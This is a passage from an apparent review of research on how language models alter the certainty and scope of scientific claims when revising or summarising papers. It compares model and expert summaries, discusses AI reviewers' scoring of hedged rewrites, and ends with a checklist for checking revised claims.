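An ungrounded qualification can still be correct. The coder checks only whether the source paragraph supports it, and a model may notice a real weakness that the authors left out. Liao and colleagues therefore had two PhD students read the full papers and judge 58 claims from GPT-6-astra's P5 rewrites. The claim tracker had marked 46 of them as retracted, and the other 12 were there to disguise the selection. The students agreed that the rewrites had changed 48 of the claims:

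| The claim, judged against the full paper | Claims changed | Both judged the change warranted | Both judged it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated or contradicted | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| An explanation that the results don't settle | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Supported | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| No agreed verdict, or unclear | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **48** | **28** | **10** |

The students agreed on 18 outright retractions by GPT-6-astra. They considered 13 warranted and one unnecessary, and none involved a claim that both found supported.

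The two verdicts in the table are closely linked, however, because once a student has decided that a claim is overstated, almost any weaker version will look warranted. The check also covers few of the softened claims, which were over three times as common as the retracted ones under this prompt. The tracker had marked 46 retractions, but the students agreed on 18, so the retraction rates in the earlier tables are probably too high.

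Two examples show why the full paper matters. The paper on ALTI, a method that estimates how much each input word contributes to a model's output, attributes its results on short sentences to those datasets being simpler. GPT-6-astra withdrew the explanation, and both students agreed, because the paper never separates sentence length from other differences between the datasets. Another paper claims that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify more. GPT-6-astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", but the paper's readability scores, which the model couldn't see, confirm the claim.

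The added qualifications did worse. The students judged 60 of them, 36 by GPT-6-astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 of the 60 were redundant, telling a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already hedged the claim. They also agreed that 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. More than a quarter of the sentences that the coder had labelled ungrounded were useful, so the rate is a better measure of departure from the source than of bad writing.

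Correcting overclaims therefore explains most of the retractions but not most of the added qualifications. A simpler version of the check, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the authors' claims from the fact sheets alone, failed. When two other students labelled 40 of the same claims, they did not both confirm any of the model's 12 verdicts that a claim was overstated or contradicted. A model's judgement that an author has claimed too much needs to be checked against the paper itself.

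### AI reviewers and human readers

Redundant qualifications might persist because reviewers reward them. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, acting as reviewers, scored rewrites by four models from 1 to 10. For all four, they gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns than to rewrites that were only polished. For GPT-6-astra, the average difference was 1.22 points in overall score and 1.84 points in soundness.

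These rewrites differ in more than their qualifications, so Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the qualifying words. Across 144 pairs, overall scores dropped by 0.82 and soundness scores by 1.12. The reviewers saw only the paragraph and were told to judge whether its claims matched its evidence, so they had good reason to prefer narrower claims. But they evidently rewarded the qualifications as a group, even though the students found most of them redundant.

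Part of the drop may come from the lost text. Scores fell by 0.41 where the deletions removed less than 15% of the words and by 1.24 where they removed more than 23%. Deleting the same number of words from other sentences would have been a useful control.

Human readers reacted differently. Four senior PhD students read 20 of GPT-6-astra's paragraphs, each in either the polished or the reviewer-oriented version:

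| Rating | Polished | Addressing a reviewer's concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort to understand (1–7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How certain the authors seem (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 100% | 100% |

The AI reviewers had rated the reviewer-oriented versions as clearer, but the people found them harder to read. The readers understood both versions well enough to answer every question, so any harm to comprehension was too small for these questions to detect. Four readers are too few to represent readers in general, and two models scoring single paragraphs are a poor substitute for peer review. An author who revises a paper until an AI reviewer gives it a high score could still make it worse.

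The study covers only English computer science papers, with one rewrite per model and prompt. Nobody knows yet whether GPT-6-astra treats a medical or historical paper the same way, and the results don't show what part of its training causes the behaviour.

### Summaries that lose the limits of a finding

Concern about AI and scientific caution used to run in the other direction. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether summaries claim more than the original study does. Ten models produced 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The two researchers looked for three kinds of broadening:

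- **Generic statements.** A result about certain patients becomes a statement about patients in general.
- **Present tense.** "Was associated with" becomes "is associated with", which extends the finding beyond the people studied.
- **Recommendations.** A description of what happened becomes advice about what to do.

In one trial, young people with type 2 diabetes took dulaglutide weekly at one of two doses, and it controlled their blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 70B summarised this as "dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

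Counting hedges is a poor test of a summary, because a summary can contain more hedges than the original and still make a broader claim. Another trial found that after hip or knee replacement, patients who took aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin. Llama's summary reads "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. The summary's claim is more general, but it contains one hedge from the 57-word CHI list, while the original contains none.

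For the medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. These experts write for other doctors, though, and a university press office might have set a lower standard.

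An odds ratio of 4.85 means that the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high, not that broad conclusions were almost five times as common. For example, broad conclusions appeared in 20% of the medical abstracts and 89% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of them, which is about 4.5 times as many. But the odds rose from 0.25 (20 ÷ 80) to 8.1 (89 ÷ 11), a ratio of 32.

Peters and Chin-Yee also used a strict standard of comparison. A summary counted as too broad if it changed the tense of a result, even where most readers would think the change harmless. They deliberately did not consider whether the original study justified the broader conclusion.

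### Asking for accuracy

Telling a model not to introduce any inaccuracies unexpectedly raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The table shows the share of summaries of the same 100 medical abstracts that had a broad conclusion, compared with 20% of the originals.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
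| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The effect varied greatly between models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly. The overall result only just passed the study's significance threshold (p = 0.020 against 0.025), and the researchers tried only one wording of the instruction. They speculate that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of something brings it to mind, but they did not test this.

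Asking for accuracy backfired in both studies. The summaries made broader claims, while GPT-6-astra's revisions gained unnecessary qualifications. An instruction to "be accurate" doesn't specify whether a model should avoid overstating claims or overqualifying them.

### A later test of certainty

No one seems to have published a direct replication with newer models. The closest test, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measures how certain a rewritten sentence sounds, not how broadly it applies. Five models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and rewrote them as news. They also paraphrased or simplified 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged which sentence in each pair sounded more certain, without being told which was the original.

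The models changed the certainty of 37.5–64% of the scientific findings when they paraphrased them and 44–75% when they turned them into news. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. By the same measure, human journalists had changed the certainty of 24% of the findings, though under different conditions. The 129 people who checked a sample of the judge's decisions agreed only weakly with one another, so a verdict on any single sentence is unreliable.

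The larger models don't all err in the same direction. These are the results for news, where the last column is the total share of changed findings minus the share that became more certain:

| Model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it, which fits the trend towards caution in the GPT series. But when it paraphrased radiology sentences, 16.2% became more certain and 2.8% became less certain. The same model can therefore add or remove caution depending on the text and the task.

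Explicit instructions to preserve certainty, keep the meaning and invent nothing made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but around 40% of the rewrites still changed it. These errors cancel out in the average, so a study that reported only the average change would make the model seem faithful.

Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero isn't a reliable fix either. It cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee but increased distortion in the tests by Belem and colleagues. Repeated rewriting is also a risk, since Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

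Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between whether models believed a claim and whether they strengthened or weakened it. They suggest that models may have learned the conventions of each genre, since journalists tend to drop hedges and radiologists use them carefully. Preference training that penalises hedges could also explain why models remove caution, but not why GPT-6-astra adds doubt. No one has yet tested either explanation directly.

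### ChatGPT essays and student essays

Earlier comparisons asked ChatGPT to write whole essays from scratch. They describe models that are now old, and their results seem to conflict.

*Rhetorical distinctions* (Jiang and Hyland, 2025) found significantly fewer hedges and boosters in ChatGPT's essays than in those of British students. This study and four related ones used 145 essays by ChatGPT and 145 by students, each about 500 words long, on topics such as transport, boxing and the lottery (Hyland, 2026, *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*). *HEDGES AND BOOSTERS IN AI AND HUMAN WRITING* (Shalevska, 2024) compared 100 essays by ChatGPT 3.5 with 100 human ones. ChatGPT used some hedges often, especially "may", but no boosters.

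The findings on hedges conflict less than they seem to. Shalevska also found that people used a wider range of hedges and boosters, and used them more often. A model can use "may" often and still hedge less overall if it rarely uses "perhaps", "seems" or "I think".

The difference in boosters, fewer in one study and none in the other, has several possible causes:

- **Model.** Shalevska used version 3.5, and Hyland warns that the other results also reflect one version of ChatGPT at one point in time.
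- **Task.** Shalevska's essays covered 100 topics. Jiang and Hyland used a handful, and their prompt asked for "a persuasive writing style", which invites confident wording.
- **Word list.** The boosters that Shalevska names are adverbs, such as "clearly" and "definitely". Hyland's lists also include verbs such as "show", so "studies show" would count as a booster in one study and perhaps not in the other.

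Running both word lists on both sets of essays would show how much of the difference comes from the lists alone.

The samples may also be less informative than their size suggests. Hyland's example prompt asks for 16 essays on one topic at once. Hyland states that ChatGPT generated each essay independently, but essays from the same prompt are likely to resemble one another, and the log-likelihood test used in these studies does not account for this.

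Genre also matters. In *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics*, hedges and boosters were prominent in both the human articles and ChatGPT's. A model may hedge little in student essays but a great deal in research articles, so results from one genre don't show how ChatGPT hedges in general.

### Checking a revised or summarised claim

An author or reader can check a claim in a few minutes, provided that the full paper is available:

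1. Find the result behind the claim in the results section or the tables. The abstract is a poor substitute, because in the test by Thelwall it usually stated the main result more strongly than the discussion did.
2. Compare the scope of the original sentence and the new one. Look for changes to the people or systems studied, the dose or setting, the comparison, the duration and the tense, and for advice that the authors didn't give.
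3. Compare the certainty. Mark every hedge, booster and reporting verb that the model added, removed or replaced, and check that any remaining doubt still belongs to the right person.
4. Ask which gap in the evidence each new qualification refers to. Keep it if the gap is real and the text doesn't already mention it. Otherwise delete it.
5. If the model weakened or withdrew a claim, decide whether the results support the original wording. For an explanation, check whether the study ruled out the alternatives.
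6. Reread the original for limitations that have disappeared.

Here is how the steps apply to four of the changes made by models in these studies:

| Change | Evidence in the paper | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew the claim that *eLife* summaries simplify more | Readability scores confirm it | Restore the claim |
| Withdrew the explanation for ALTI's results on short sentences | The paper never isolates the effect of length | Accept the change |
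| Added "in the evaluated settings" to a sentence about translation experiments | The sentence already names the kinds of translation tested | Delete the addition |
| Called dulaglutide "effective and safe" | Two doses beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people | Restore the doses, comparison and duration |
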